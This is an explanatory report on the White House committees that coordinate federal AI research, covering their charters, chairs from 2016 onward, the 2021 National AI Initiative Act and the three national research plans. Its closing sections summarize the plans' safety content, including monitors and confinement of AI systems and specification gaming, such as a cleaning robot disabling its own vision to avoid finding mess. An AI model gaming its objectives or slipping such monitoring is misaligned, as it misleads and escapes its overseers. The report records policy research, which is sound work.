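# The White House committees on AI research and their chairs, 2016 to 2026

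## What are these committees, and what may their chairs do?

More than thirty US federal agencies take part in research on artificial intelligence, and the White House has coordinated this work through two committees. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) was created in May 2016. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose members hold more senior posts, was created in May 2018. Both belong to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a Cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across the government. They oversee the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan (the national AI research plan) and advise the White House on research priorities. They do not award grants or regulate AI companies. In January 2021, the National AI Initiative Act also required that an interagency AI committee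 exist and set its own rule on who chairs it.

### The council and the office that runs it

President Bill Clinton created the NSTC on 23 November 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*. He made the President its chairman and gave seats to the Vice President, Cabinet secretaries and the heads of several agencies. If the President is away, the Vice President presides. If both are away, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology presides.

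In practice the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) runs the NSTC. Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the President on science, and its director chairs the council, according to the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page. The President designates the director as chair, according to an archived White House page on the council. The director need not also be the President's science assistant. Kelvin Droegemeier, whom the Senate confirmed as director in January 2019, managed the council without that title, according to the Congressional Research Service.

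Clinton's order requires all departments and agencies to coordinate science policy through the council and to share information about their research budget requests. The council can only advise on those budgets, by sending recommendations to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's annual budget request. The order also allows the council to work through committees, which is the legal basis for both AI committees.

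### The subcommittee of 2016

The MLAI Subcommittee sits under the NSTC's Committee on Technology. Its first charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide talk by Garris, one of its co-chairs. Its members were seven White House offices and nineteen departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration. The co-chairs came from the Department of Commerce, the State Department and OSTP.

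The subcommittee had seven functions. It was to:

- advise its parent bodies on federal AI efforts;
- coordinate the government's own use of AI;
- support the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research;
- help agencies with shared questions such as standards, testing, privacy and training;
- bring AI into federal efforts to diversify the scientific workforce;
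- publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD;
- report on how the government was applying AI and how the private sector was developing it.

NITRD did most of the sixth of these jobs. According to Garris, a NITRD task force drafted the research plan between June and September 2016, while the subcommittee drafted a separate policy report. Both appeared that October.

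The subcommittee continued beyond its first charter. In a later charter covering all its committees, the National Science and Technology Council set the MLAI Subcommittee's term to end on 31 December 2021. By then the co-chairs came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, part of Commerce), the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and OSTP. The State Department no longer had a co-chair but remained a member.

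### The Select Committee's charter

The Select Committee's charter is dated 10 May 2018, the day of a White House summit on AI for industry. Some official pages, such as one the Biden White House kept online, date the committee's creation to June 2018, when it first met.

In the charter the National Science and Technology Council defined the committee's purpose as making federal AI research more effective and productive, and assigned it five functions:

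- to help agencies plan, coordinate and communicate about AI research;
- to define priorities that cut across agencies, including those critical to national security, and recommend options to the administration;
- to encourage agency programmes and partnerships with universities and industry that promote competitiveness and jobs;
- to find ways of improving federal datasets and opening federal data and computers to outside researchers;
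- to coordinate with other NSTC committees and help documents from its working groups through the council's clearance.

Membership was narrower than the subcommittee's and was tied to specific posts. The agency members were the under secretaries responsible for standards at Commerce, for research and engineering at Defense and for science at Energy, plus the directors of NSF, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. The National Security Council, OMB, the office of the federal chief information officer and OSTP sent representatives. One chair each came from OSTP, which is a White House office, NSF, the main funder of university science, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

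The only power the charter expressly reserves for the co-chairs is to bring in other departments, agencies and White House offices as needed. Under the National Science and Technology Council's later general charter, committees direct and prioritise the work of the bodies beneath them. On major research issues, the co-chairs, even those who run large agencies, recommend action to the OSTP director for approval.

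President Donald Trump added some duties in an executive order of February 2019. Agencies had to tell the co-chairs each year how they would give AI priority in existing fellowship and training programmes, and the committee had to lend technical expertise to a National Council for the American Worker. The second duty was still formally in force in 2025, though OSTP told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the council no longer existed. GAO reported this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI requirements and the bodies that carry them out.

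### How a task moves through the layers

A third body, the AI Interagency Working Group, sits below the two committees. It dates from 2018 and belongs to NITRD, which lists 32 participating agencies. Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI, wrote in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* in 2019 that the Select Committee was made up of the government's most senior research officials, the MLAI Subcommittee of officials with authority over AI research budgets, and the working group of agency experts.

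The layers overlap. The MLAI Subcommittee reports to the Committee on Technology, but it also serves as what both the White House and GAO call the "operations and implementation arm" of the Select Committee. The layers also started at different times. In June 2018, weeks after the Select Committee was created, officials were still choosing leaders for the NITRD working group, according to Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018).

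The revision of the 2016 research plan is an example of this arrangement. In August 2018 the administration directed the Select Committee to update the plan, according to the White House's *AI for American Innovation* page. The committee published a request for information, a public notice asking for comments, on 26 September. NITRD lists that notice among the activities its working group coordinated, so the lower-level group was handling the process from early on.

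On 30 November the senior officials met for the second time. They discussed a summary of the public's responses and ways to track whether agencies carried out the plan, then gave "tasking guidance" to the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), the working group was to draft the updated plan and design the tracking method. The updated plan came out in June 2019. That September, agencies for the first time reported their non-defence spending on AI research according to the plan, which gave the committee a baseline.

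### What Congress required in 2021

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defence authorisation law, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. The Act set up a federal programme, the National AI Initiative, to coordinate AI research, education and standards. Section 9413 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code covers the interagency committee.

Subsection (a) requires the OSTP director, acting through the NSTC, to "establish or designate" an interagency committee to coordinate federal work under the Initiative. Subsection (b) makes the OSTP director one co-chair. The director selects the other, and that seat rotates every year among representatives of Commerce, NSF and Energy. Under subsection (c), agencies join by agreement between the OSTP director and the agency's head, rather than from a list set by Congress.

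Subsection (d) requires the committee to coordinate research, education and training, to produce a strategic plan by 1 January 2023, and to update it at least every three years. The plan must contain goals, priorities and metrics, and address seven subjects specified by Congress, including long-term funding, shared datasets, and research on safety, bias and other social questions. NITRD dates the next published plan to May 2023, more than four months after the deadline. Counted from that publication, the three years ended in May 2026.

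The same subsection requires the committee to send OMB a proposed coordinated budget for the Initiative each year, as part of the President's budget request. The committee must also take account of advice from outside the government, including from a new National AI Advisory Committee. Subsection (e) requires an annual report to fifteen House and Senate committees within 90 days of the President's budget request. The report must summarise two years of AI budgets and break down the spending of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and NSF. The Select Committee's 2018 charter did not require it to report to Congress.

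Congress created a National AI Initiative Office to give technical and administrative help to the interagency committee and the advisory committee, act as the contact point on federal AI activities, and run public outreach. The OSTP director appoints the office's director. OSTP launched the office on 12 January 2021 with Lynne Parker as founding director. According to the announcement in ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), the Select Committee would oversee the office, which the statute permits but does not specify.

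Congress also barred anyone working under the Initiative from directing or interfering with intelligence activities, under section 9411 of the U.S. Code, though coordinating with the intelligence agencies is one of the Initiative's purposes. The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), which staff prepared for a hearing in January 2026, lists renewal as one of the hearing's aims.

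### Did the Act "codify" the Select Committee?

People often say that the Act codified the Select Committee, meaning that Congress wrote an existing White House body into law. The claim goes back to the White House's announcement of the National AI Initiative Office, which said the Act "codified into law and expanded" many existing AI policies and listed the Select Committee among them. In the trade press, MeriTalk's *White House Launches National AI Initiative Office* simplified this further, reporting that the bill set a permanent role for the committee.

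Section 9413 of the statute, however, never names the Select Committee. Congress required an interagency committee, and the words "establish or designate" let OSTP create a new one or adapt an existing one. The announcement was worded more carefully about the Select Committee than about other items in its list. It described the committee as "being expanded and made permanent" to serve as the body the Act refers to, which was a White House decision. A later OSTP director could designate a different NSTC committee without Congress amending the law.

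The rules on chairs differ too. In 2018 there were three chairs, and OSTP could fill its own with an official below the director, as it did with Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the President for technology policy. Congress provided for two chairs and required the OSTP director to take one. The Senate confirms the director, and the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* notes that confirmed officials sometimes have more influence in dealings between agencies. The second chair rotates among NSF, which had a permanent chair in 2018, Commerce, and Energy. DARPA has no chair and cannot enter the rotation because it belongs to the Department of Defense.

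The White House updated the Select Committee's charter to fit the Act on 5 January 2021, four days after the Act took effect, according to the list in its *Key Strategic Documents*. The White House's description of the committee's work now included overseeing the annual coordinated AI budget and helping to coordinate the national AI research institutes, both of which appear in the Act.

It is less clear when the chairs changed. The archived White House page on the NSTC, from the end of Trump's first term, still listed chairs from OSTP, NSF and DARPA, and did not mark the committee with the asterisk it used for bodies mandated by Congress, but the page may have been out of date. By September 2025, GAO was describing the Select Committee using the Act's rule, under which the OSTP director serves alongside a chair that rotates yearly among Commerce, NSF and Energy. The Select Committee therefore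 does the statutory committee's job, and it is more accurate to call it "designated" than "codified".

### Who controls the money

The chairs can call senior officials together, set the agenda, assign drafting and move documents towards publication, but these powers do not let them spend another agency's money. When agencies write their budget proposals, they take the research plan into account "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions", in the White House's words. OMB then settles the President's request, and Congress decides what to appropriate. The Act's coordinated AI budget enters this process as a proposal to OMB.

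Some chairs can direct money through their other jobs. An NSF director, for example, can steer NSF's programmes towards the plan, within what Congress allows. OSTP helps OMB set research priorities every year, and the two offices send agencies a joint memo on them. An OSTP director who chairs the committee can therefore press the same priorities in both the committee and the memo.

The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) reported that some experts thought the NSTC had too little authority over agencies, and that some scientists wanted the OSTP director to have more say in the budget.

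OSTP's own resources are also small. Congress gave it about $5.5 million a year from 2014 to 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). In the 2022 fiscal year its own budget paid for the equivalent of 26 full-time employees, but a staff list from that October had 136 names. CRS found that most of the difference was temporary staff: fellows, people on loan from universities and other outside bodies, and civil servants whose home agencies usually keep paying them. OSTP therefore depends for part of its workforce on the agencies it is supposed to coordinate.

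## Who chaired the committees from 2016 to January 2025?

OSTP has shared the chair positions on both committees with officials who kept full-time posts at other agencies. These officials were agency heads and under secretaries on the Select Committee, and mostly deputies, assistant directors and laboratory managers on the MLAI Subcommittee.

The best evidence for the chairs' names is the roster that the National Science and Technology Council prints at the front of many of its reports. Rosters in four reports cover most of the period: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023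 Update* (2023). The names for 2018 and 2019 come from the White House and two news sites, Defense One and AIwire (2019).

A roster shows who held a seat in a given month, but not when they took it or left. Each period below runs from the first roster that lists a person to the last, so the real terms were probably longer. A dash means that no roster lists anyone for that period.

| Committee | Name | Office held | Period | Source |
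|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAI Subcommittee | Ed Felten | Deputy US chief technology officer, OSTP | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Michael Garris | Senior scientist, NIST | October 2016 to 2017 | National Science and Technology Council, 2016; Garris |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Daniel Oates | Foreign affairs officer, State Department | 2017 | Garris |
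| MLAI Subcommittee | — | OSTP seat | 2017 | — |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Jim Kurose | Assistant director for AI, OSTP | June 2018 | Defense One |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Charles Romine | Director, Information Technology Laboratory, NIST | June 2018 to November 2020 | Defense One; National Science and Technology Council, 2020 |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Stephen Binkley | Senior official, Department of Energy | June 2018 to May 2023 | Defense One; National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
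| MLAI Subcommittee | Erwin Gianchandani | Senior official, NSF | June 2018 to May 2023 | Defense One; National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Lynne Parker | Deputy US chief technology officer, OSTP | November 2020 to July 2022 | National Science and Technology Council, 2020; National Science and Technology Council, 2022 |
| MLAI Subcommittee | Elham Tabassi | Chief of staff, later associate director, Information Technology Laboratory, NIST | July 2022 to May 2023 | National Science and Technology Council, 2022; National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
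| MLAI Subcommittee | Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Senior policy advisor, OSTP | May 2023 | National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
| MLAI Subcommittee | — | All seats | June 2023 to January 2025 | — |
| Select Committee | Michael Kratsios | Deputy assistant to the President for technology policy, later US chief technology officer | June 2018 to November 2020 | Defense One; National Science and Technology Council, 2020 |
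| Select Committee | France Córdova | Director, NSF | June 2018 to June 2019 | Defense One; AIwire |
| Select Committee | Steven Walker | Director, DARPA | June to November 2018 | Defense One; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Select Committee | Peter Highnam | Director, DARPA (as listed) | Undated, August 2019 or later | White House |
| Select Committee | — | NSF seat | July 2019 to October 2020 | — |
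| Select Committee | Sethuraman Panchanathan | Director, NSF | November 2020; May 2023 (rotating co-chair) | National Science and Technology Council, 2020; National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
| Select Committee | Victoria Coleman | Director, DARPA | November 2020 | National Science and Technology Council, 2020 |
| Select Committee | — | All seats | December 2020 to April 2023 | — |
| Select Committee | Arati Prabhakar | Director, OSTP | May 2023 (chair) | National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
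| Select Committee | Laurie Locascio | Under secretary for standards and technology, Commerce | May 2023 (rotating co-chair) | National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
| Select Committee | Geraldine Richmond | Under secretary for science and innovation, Energy | May 2023 (rotating co-chair) | National Science and Technology Council, 2023 |
| Select Committee | — | All seats | June 2023 to January 2025 | — |

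### Felten, Garris and the first subcommittee

Felten announced the MLAI Subcommittee in a White House blog post in early May 2016 and co-chaired it with Garris. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, was its executive secretary. Above them were Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, and John Holdren, who directed OSTP, chaired the NSTC and was President Barack Obama's science assistant.

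The subcommittee had about five months to produce its policy report. OSTP and its partners held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, in Seattle, Washington DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. OSTP also received 161 responses to its June request for information. The report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made 23 recommendations by Garris's count, ranging from regulation to the training of AI specialists. The Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred, and Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter on 12 October. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years.

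On 15 June, Felten and Garris's subcommittee directed NITRD to produce the first national AI research plan, and NITRD set up a task force to write it. According to the roster in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), Lynne Parker, a division director at NSF, and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force. Garris was also a member.

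By 2017 Felten was no longer listed as a chair. Garris at that time listed himself and Daniel Oates of the State Department as co-chairs, and OSTP as a third co-chair without naming a person. The State Department was probably a new co-chair, since the October 2016 roster lists it as an ordinary member.

### The launch of the Select Committee

The White House announced the Select Committee on 10 May 2018 at a summit of more than 100 people, including senior officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) linked the announcement to calls for a formal US strategy as China and other countries invested heavily.

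Speaking for the administration, Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer, said AI would need the combined efforts of industry, universities and government. He also accepted that some job losses were inevitable and said the government could not wait for the market to deal with them, according to FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. At the committee's first meeting, he told members that his office had proposed it earlier that year.

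That meeting took place in June 2018, with Kratsios, Córdova and Walker as co-chairs. The other members included Walter Copan, the director of NIST; Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; Paul Dabbar, the Energy Department's under secretary for science; and Matheny, who had co-led the 2016 task force. They discussed the Energy Department's new Summit supercomputer, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a research partnership between DARPA and NSF. In a statement afterwards, the co-chairs called American leadership in AI critical to national security and economic competitiveness, and said keeping it would require sustained federal research funding and a supply of trained people.

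The MLAI Subcommittee was already two years old at the time of this meeting, although Defense One reported that the members "established" it there. In June 2018 it gained new chairs and the job of carrying out the Select Committee's decisions. The new chairs were more senior than Garris and Oates. Kurose, for instance, had run NSF's computing directorate, with an annual budget of more than $900 million, before he moved to OSTP, according to NIST's *Jim Kurose* (2018).

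At the second meeting, on 30 November, agencies reported on what they had started since the summer, including DARPA's "AI Next" research campaign, an NSF programme to give researchers access to commercial cloud computing, and Department of Transportation guidance on automated vehicles. In a joint statement afterwards, the three co-chairs credited the country's position in AI to long-term support for fundamental research, and listed the committee's current work on the research plan and on better use of federal resources. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the full statement, which contains no deadline or promise of money.

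### Why Kratsios held the OSTP seat

When the Select Committee began work, OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director, and Kratsios ran its technology policy. He remained co-chair of the committee after Droegemeier became director in January 2019. The November 2020 roster lists Droegemeier as chair of the NSTC and Kratsios as co-chair of the Select Committee.

Droegemeier and Kratsios seem to have divided the council's work by subject. The archived White House page about the NSTC lists Droegemeier as a co-chair of four committees, on science, science education, the research enterprise and research environments. It lists Kratsios as a co-chair of the Select Committee and the Committee on Technology, the two bodies above the MLAI Subcommittee.

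Kratsios's rank rose during this time. Trump nominated him as US chief technology officer in March 2019 and the Senate confirmed him that August, according to FedScoop's *Winter Casey, Lynne Parker named deputy US CTOs*. In June 2019 he alone signed the letter that opens the updated research plan. In November 2020 he sent Trump the committee's recommendations on cloud computing, which Trump had asked for in his February 2019 executive order on AI. Kratsios returned to government in 2025 as OSTP director.

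The other two seats changed hands. Córdova was still co-chair in June 2019, when she said NSF was proud to have helped shape the updated plan. Panchanathan had the NSF seat by November 2020. Droegemeier was acting director of NSF for part of the time between them, so he may have held the NSF seat while Kratsios held OSTP's. He would have if the seat went with the office, but he isn't listed in that seat on any roster, and the archived page gives the NSF co-chair only as "Director, NSF".

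At DARPA, Highnam probably came between Walker and Coleman. The archived page lists him alongside Kratsios, whom it identifies as chief technology officer, a title Kratsios did not have until August 2019. Coleman had taken over by November 2020, so the page was probably out of date when Trump left office.

### Lynne Parker's career in government

Parker worked on federal AI policy under Obama, Trump, Biden, and then Trump again. She is a roboticist who spent several years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and joined the University of Tennessee in 2002. Her 1994 doctoral dissertation was the first anywhere on systems of multiple robots, according to NIST's *Lynne Parker Biography*.

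In 2015 and 2016, in her first government post, she ran the NSF division that funds AI research and co-led the task force on the first research plan. She then went back to Tennessee and became interim dean of engineering. In August 2018 she joined OSTP as assistant director for AI, the title Kurose had held that June, according to SC19's *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative* (2019), an interview for a supercomputing conference. She helped lead the drafting of the February 2019 executive order, according to her SC19 speaker's biography. A month after Trump signed it, OSTP opened AI.gov, a single website for the government's AI work.

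Parker became deputy US chief technology officer in November 2019. By November 2020 she was also co-chair of the MLAI Subcommittee. She may have taken over from Kurose well before that, since she had held his old job since 2018, but no roster from the intervening months confirms it. She was never listed as a chair of the Select Committee. She influenced it through the subcommittee and, from January 2021, through the National AI Initiative Office, which she directed from its launch.

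She kept all three roles when the administration changed. In June 2021 the White House also named her and Gianchandani co-chairs of a task force that Congress had ordered in the National AI Initiative Act. The task force's twelve members, from government, universities and companies, had to design a shared national facility where researchers and students could get computing power and data.

Parker announced that she was leaving in August 2022. OSTP told FedScoop that she had been on loan from her university for all four years (*White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step down*, 2022). She returned to Tennessee and became an associate vice chancellor and director of the university's AI Tennessee Initiative, according to *Dr. Lynne Parker*, a biography from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

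Lynne Parker returned to OSTP in January 2025, this time as principal deputy director. She left later that year, soon after the administration released its AI Action Plan, a list of federal AI policy actions, in July. According to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*, she said she had aimed to help the office start quickly under the new administration and was going back to retirement.

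### The Biden years

The MLAI Subcommittee changed little under Biden. Binkley and Gianchandani, co-chairs since June 2018, were still serving in May 2023, though both had changed jobs within their agencies. By July 2022, Tabassi had replaced Romine, her superior at the NIST laboratory. Faisal D'Souza, of NITRD's coordination office, is listed as executive secretary in the 2020, 2022 and 2023 rosters and had been technical coordinator of the 2016 task force.

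This continuity helped the subcommittee finish work it had begun under Trump. In the November 2020 cloud report, the Select Committee had told it to set up three task forces within 90 days, on training researchers to use cloud services, managing their log-ins and making software work across providers. The Select Committee had also asked for yearly reports on agencies' pilot projects. In 2021 the subcommittee collected the agencies' experience and held talks with cloud companies, with help from the non-profit Internet2. It published the results in July 2022. Agencies had found that renting cloud services gave researchers advanced chips faster than buying the hardware did, but they had trouble with managing log-ins and with the cost of storing data. Two of the chairs, Parker and Gianchandani, helped write both reports.

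The Select Committee's chairs are harder to trace. The Act required the OSTP director to be one of them from January 2021. Eric Lander was director in June 2021, and Alondra Nelson, a deputy director, was performing the director's duties in July 2022. The July 2022 roster names Nelson as chair of the NSTC, but it covers only the MLAI Subcommittee, not the Select Committee.

The next full roster is from May 2023. Prabhakar, the OSTP director, was chair, and the "rotating co-chairs" were Locascio (Commerce), Panchanathan (NSF) and Richmond (Energy). DARPA had lost its seat. The switch to the Act's rule therefore happened between November 2020 and May 2023. The roster does not fit the Act exactly, though, because the National Science and Technology Council listed all three rotating officials without saying whose turn it was that year.

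Prabhakar and her co-chairs put their names to the 2023 update of the plan, but a separate team of 27 people wrote it. Ten were from NIST and none were from OSTP. Tabassi was the only team member who also chaired either committee.

DeBlanc-Knowles, who had helped write the 2022 cloud report, took over Parker's seat on the MLAI Subcommittee. The record does not show who succeeded Parker in her other post, director of the National AI Initiative Office. FedScoop reported in August 2022 that her successor was not clear, and the May 2023 roster lists no director of the office.

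## What did the 2016, 2019 and 2023 research plans say?

The first national AI research plan came out in October 2016 with a separate report on AI policy. Officials revised the plan in 2019 and 2023, each time keeping all the existing strategies and adding one.

### The policy report of October 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the MLAI Subcommittee's policy report, mainly covered regulation, jobs, fairness, safety and weapons. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops that preceded it, and over 3,500 more watched the Washington session online, according to the National Science and Technology Council. OSTP's request for information drew 161 responses. Respondents generally thought that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that stage and that agencies should adapt existing rules, such as those on motor vehicles. The subcommittee similarly said that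 regulators should first ask whether existing rules covered a risk.

Three of the recommendations were about tracking progress in AI. The subcommittee was to report regularly to senior officials on that progress and keep a list of milestones that might signal that general AI was approaching, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The government was also to follow progress in other countries, and companies were to keep it informed of their own progress, including how soon they might reach a milestone.

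Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing housework as well as a person. The second was a single method that did the work of several. The third was solving a particular technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all the tasks in that example. The subcommittee also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

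Holdren and Smith wrote in the covering letter that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years, which was a mainstream view in 2016. The Committee on Technology agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. But in one survey that the National Science and Technology Council cited, half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040.

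The forecast's 20 years end in 2036. In December 2026, about halfway through, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the leading laboratories' code and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One of the committee's main reasons for its forecast, that decades of work on narrow systems had made little progress towards general ones, no longer holds.

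The report's advice on superintelligent AI was based on the same forecast. The Committee on Technology concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the committee advised, the government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument depends on when general AI arrives. If it is decades away, work on today's systems can build the skills needed for later ones. If it comes sooner, a government that took the fears seriously might want measures it would otherwise have no reason to adopt, such as limits on training very capable systems.

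### From seven strategies to nine

The MLAI Subcommittee had told the NITRD task force that wrote the research plan to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and to address the supply of AI researchers. Besides the public's responses, the task force used information that OMB had collected from every agency that funded research on information technology. In the plan, the National Science and Technology Council set out seven strategies:

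1. invest in AI research for the long term;
2. develop ways for people and AI to work together;
3. understand and deal with AI's ethical, legal and social effects;
4. make AI systems safe and secure;
5. build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI;
6. measure AI with standards and benchmarks;
7. find out what AI research workforce the country needs.

For the 2019 edition, the Select Committee asked the public whether any of the seven strategies needed revising or replacing. It received nearly 50 responses, and agencies reviewed the plan separately. Nobody asked the committee to drop a strategy. A team of 22 then wrote the update, including Parker and Kurose, who were co-chairs of the MLAI Subcommittee by June 2019. The team reprinted the 2016 text almost unchanged and put a shaded box of new material at the top of each strategy. The National Science and Technology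 Council warned readers that some of the older details might be out of date.

Many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with companies, whose own AI research was growing fast. This led to the eighth strategy, on public-private partnerships, which covers joint research projects, jointly funded research programmes, shared facilities and training. NSF, for example, had teamed up with the Partnership on AI, a group that studies AI's effects, to support high-risk research on the social and technical sides of AI.

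The 2023 edition was a more thorough rewrite. OSTP asked for comments in February 2022 and received just over 60. Most touched on AI's ethical, legal and social effects or on safety and security, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The request went out nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than a year before it released GPT-4, which the plan mentions by name. The government must therefore have added at least some of the material on generative AI after the consultation.

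The 2023 plan kept all eight strategies but reworded some of them. The first, for example, now called for "fundamental and responsible" research. The plan also added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, which covers trustworthy AI, shared standards, exchanges of ideas and experts, and AI for problems such as environmental sustainability and healthcare. In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council had already recognised the importance of cooperating with allies, while protecting American research from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

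### The case for public money

All three editions of the plan argue that companies do too little basic research because everyone benefits from it but only the organisation that does it pays. In the 2016 policy report, the National Science and Technology Council cited economic studies suggesting that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

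The 2016 task force expected industry to neglect two kinds of work. One was research that takes decades to pay off. The task force pointed out that the World Wide Web and deep learning both had foundations in the 1960s and needed some 30 more years of research. The other was AI for purposes without a consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection. The National Science and Technology Council also cited Siri as a consumer product that came from public research. DARPA had funded work on a software assistant that could learn from experience, and encouraged the researchers to commercialise it. They founded Siri Inc. in 2007, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

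By 2019 industry was investing heavily in AI. Kratsios wrote in the plan's opening letter that the government had to keep re-examining its priorities to avoid needlessly duplicating companies' work. The new strategy on partnerships is in tension with this aim, since companies are most likely to join projects they already want. The National Science and Technology Council partly dealt with the problem by describing the jointly funded programmes as open, "precompetitive" research, meaning work done before companies compete over products.

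In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council still wrote about challenges that other sectors would not take on alone, but it was now also worried about access. Large technology companies and rich universities had computers and data that other researchers lacked, and many AI researchers were leaving universities for industry to get them. Some kinds of testing, especially of very large models, were too expensive for any one company or institution. In response, the 2023 plan supported public infrastructure, namely the shared national computing facility that Parker and Gianchandani's task force had designed, and more federal testing like NIST's tests of commercial face recognition software.

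The plans' passages on general-purpose AI reflect how much industry did between 2016 and 2023. The 2016 plan described it as a distant goal that would need a long research effort. The 2023 plan cited examples of progress towards it, including the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-4, from OpenAI. Much of the further research it called for was about the faults of such models, including made-up statements, bias, poor security and outputs that are hard to explain.

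### Safety and security in the three editions

The fourth strategy kept its title in every edition, but its contents changed. In 2016 the task force gave four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. A system may meet conditions its designers never considered. If it keeps learning after release, its behaviour may become hard to predict. Programmers may give it goals other than the ones they meant. And how people respond to a system can affect how safely it works.

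The task force asked for research on explaining AI's decisions, building trust, checking that systems work as intended, and defending them against attack. It also included a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", the problem of making a system's goals match human ones. AI might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To prepare for this, the National Science and Technology Council called for four kinds of research:

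- monitors within a system that check whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend;
- value frameworks that a system provably cannot undo by modifying itself.

AI safety researchers were working on these questions at the time, and the task force cited several of their papers. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. He had spoken at the government's Pittsburgh workshop that June.

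The 2019 plan reprinted the passage on long-term safety word for word. Most of its new material was about attacks that could make an AI system do the wrong thing with altered inputs, learn the wrong thing from corrupted training data, or reveal private information from that data. It said technical solutions "remain elusive". It also said that methods for evaluating and containing AI had to keep up with its growing capabilities, which bears on long-term safety too. The National Science and Technology Council listed three research programmes under this strategy, two from the intelligence agencies' research arm and one from DARPA. All three were about defending AI against attack, and none was about value alignment or self-modifying systems. The other examples were guidance on automated vehicles and a Pentagon commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

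The 2023 plan replaced the old headings with two, on building safe AI and on securing it. It gave long-term risk one paragraph, in which the National Science and Technology Council named the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, which might arise "through self-modifying AI or other means". The earlier passage had not used those words. The plan also added the dangers that society might come to depend on AI so deeply that it caused large problems nobody could predict, and that a system might meet its numerical targets without doing the task people wanted, known as specification gaming.

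However, this passage left out the four kinds of research from the 2016 plan, and value alignment no longer had a heading. It said only that the risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. It was more direct about the danger than the 2016 plan, but gave agencies fewer ideas about what to fund.

Oddly, they also classed specification gaming as a long-term risk. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had treated a very similar problem as a practical matter of robot design. Its example, from Amodei's paper, was a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision to avoid finding any mess.

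The 2023 edition was stronger on more immediate problems. It raised the question of how much testing is enough before anyone releases a system whose behaviour varies or is hard to explain. It called for tools that would let researchers outside the big companies study the largest models. It also noted that developers relied on only a few software tools, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many systems.

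### Plans without budgets

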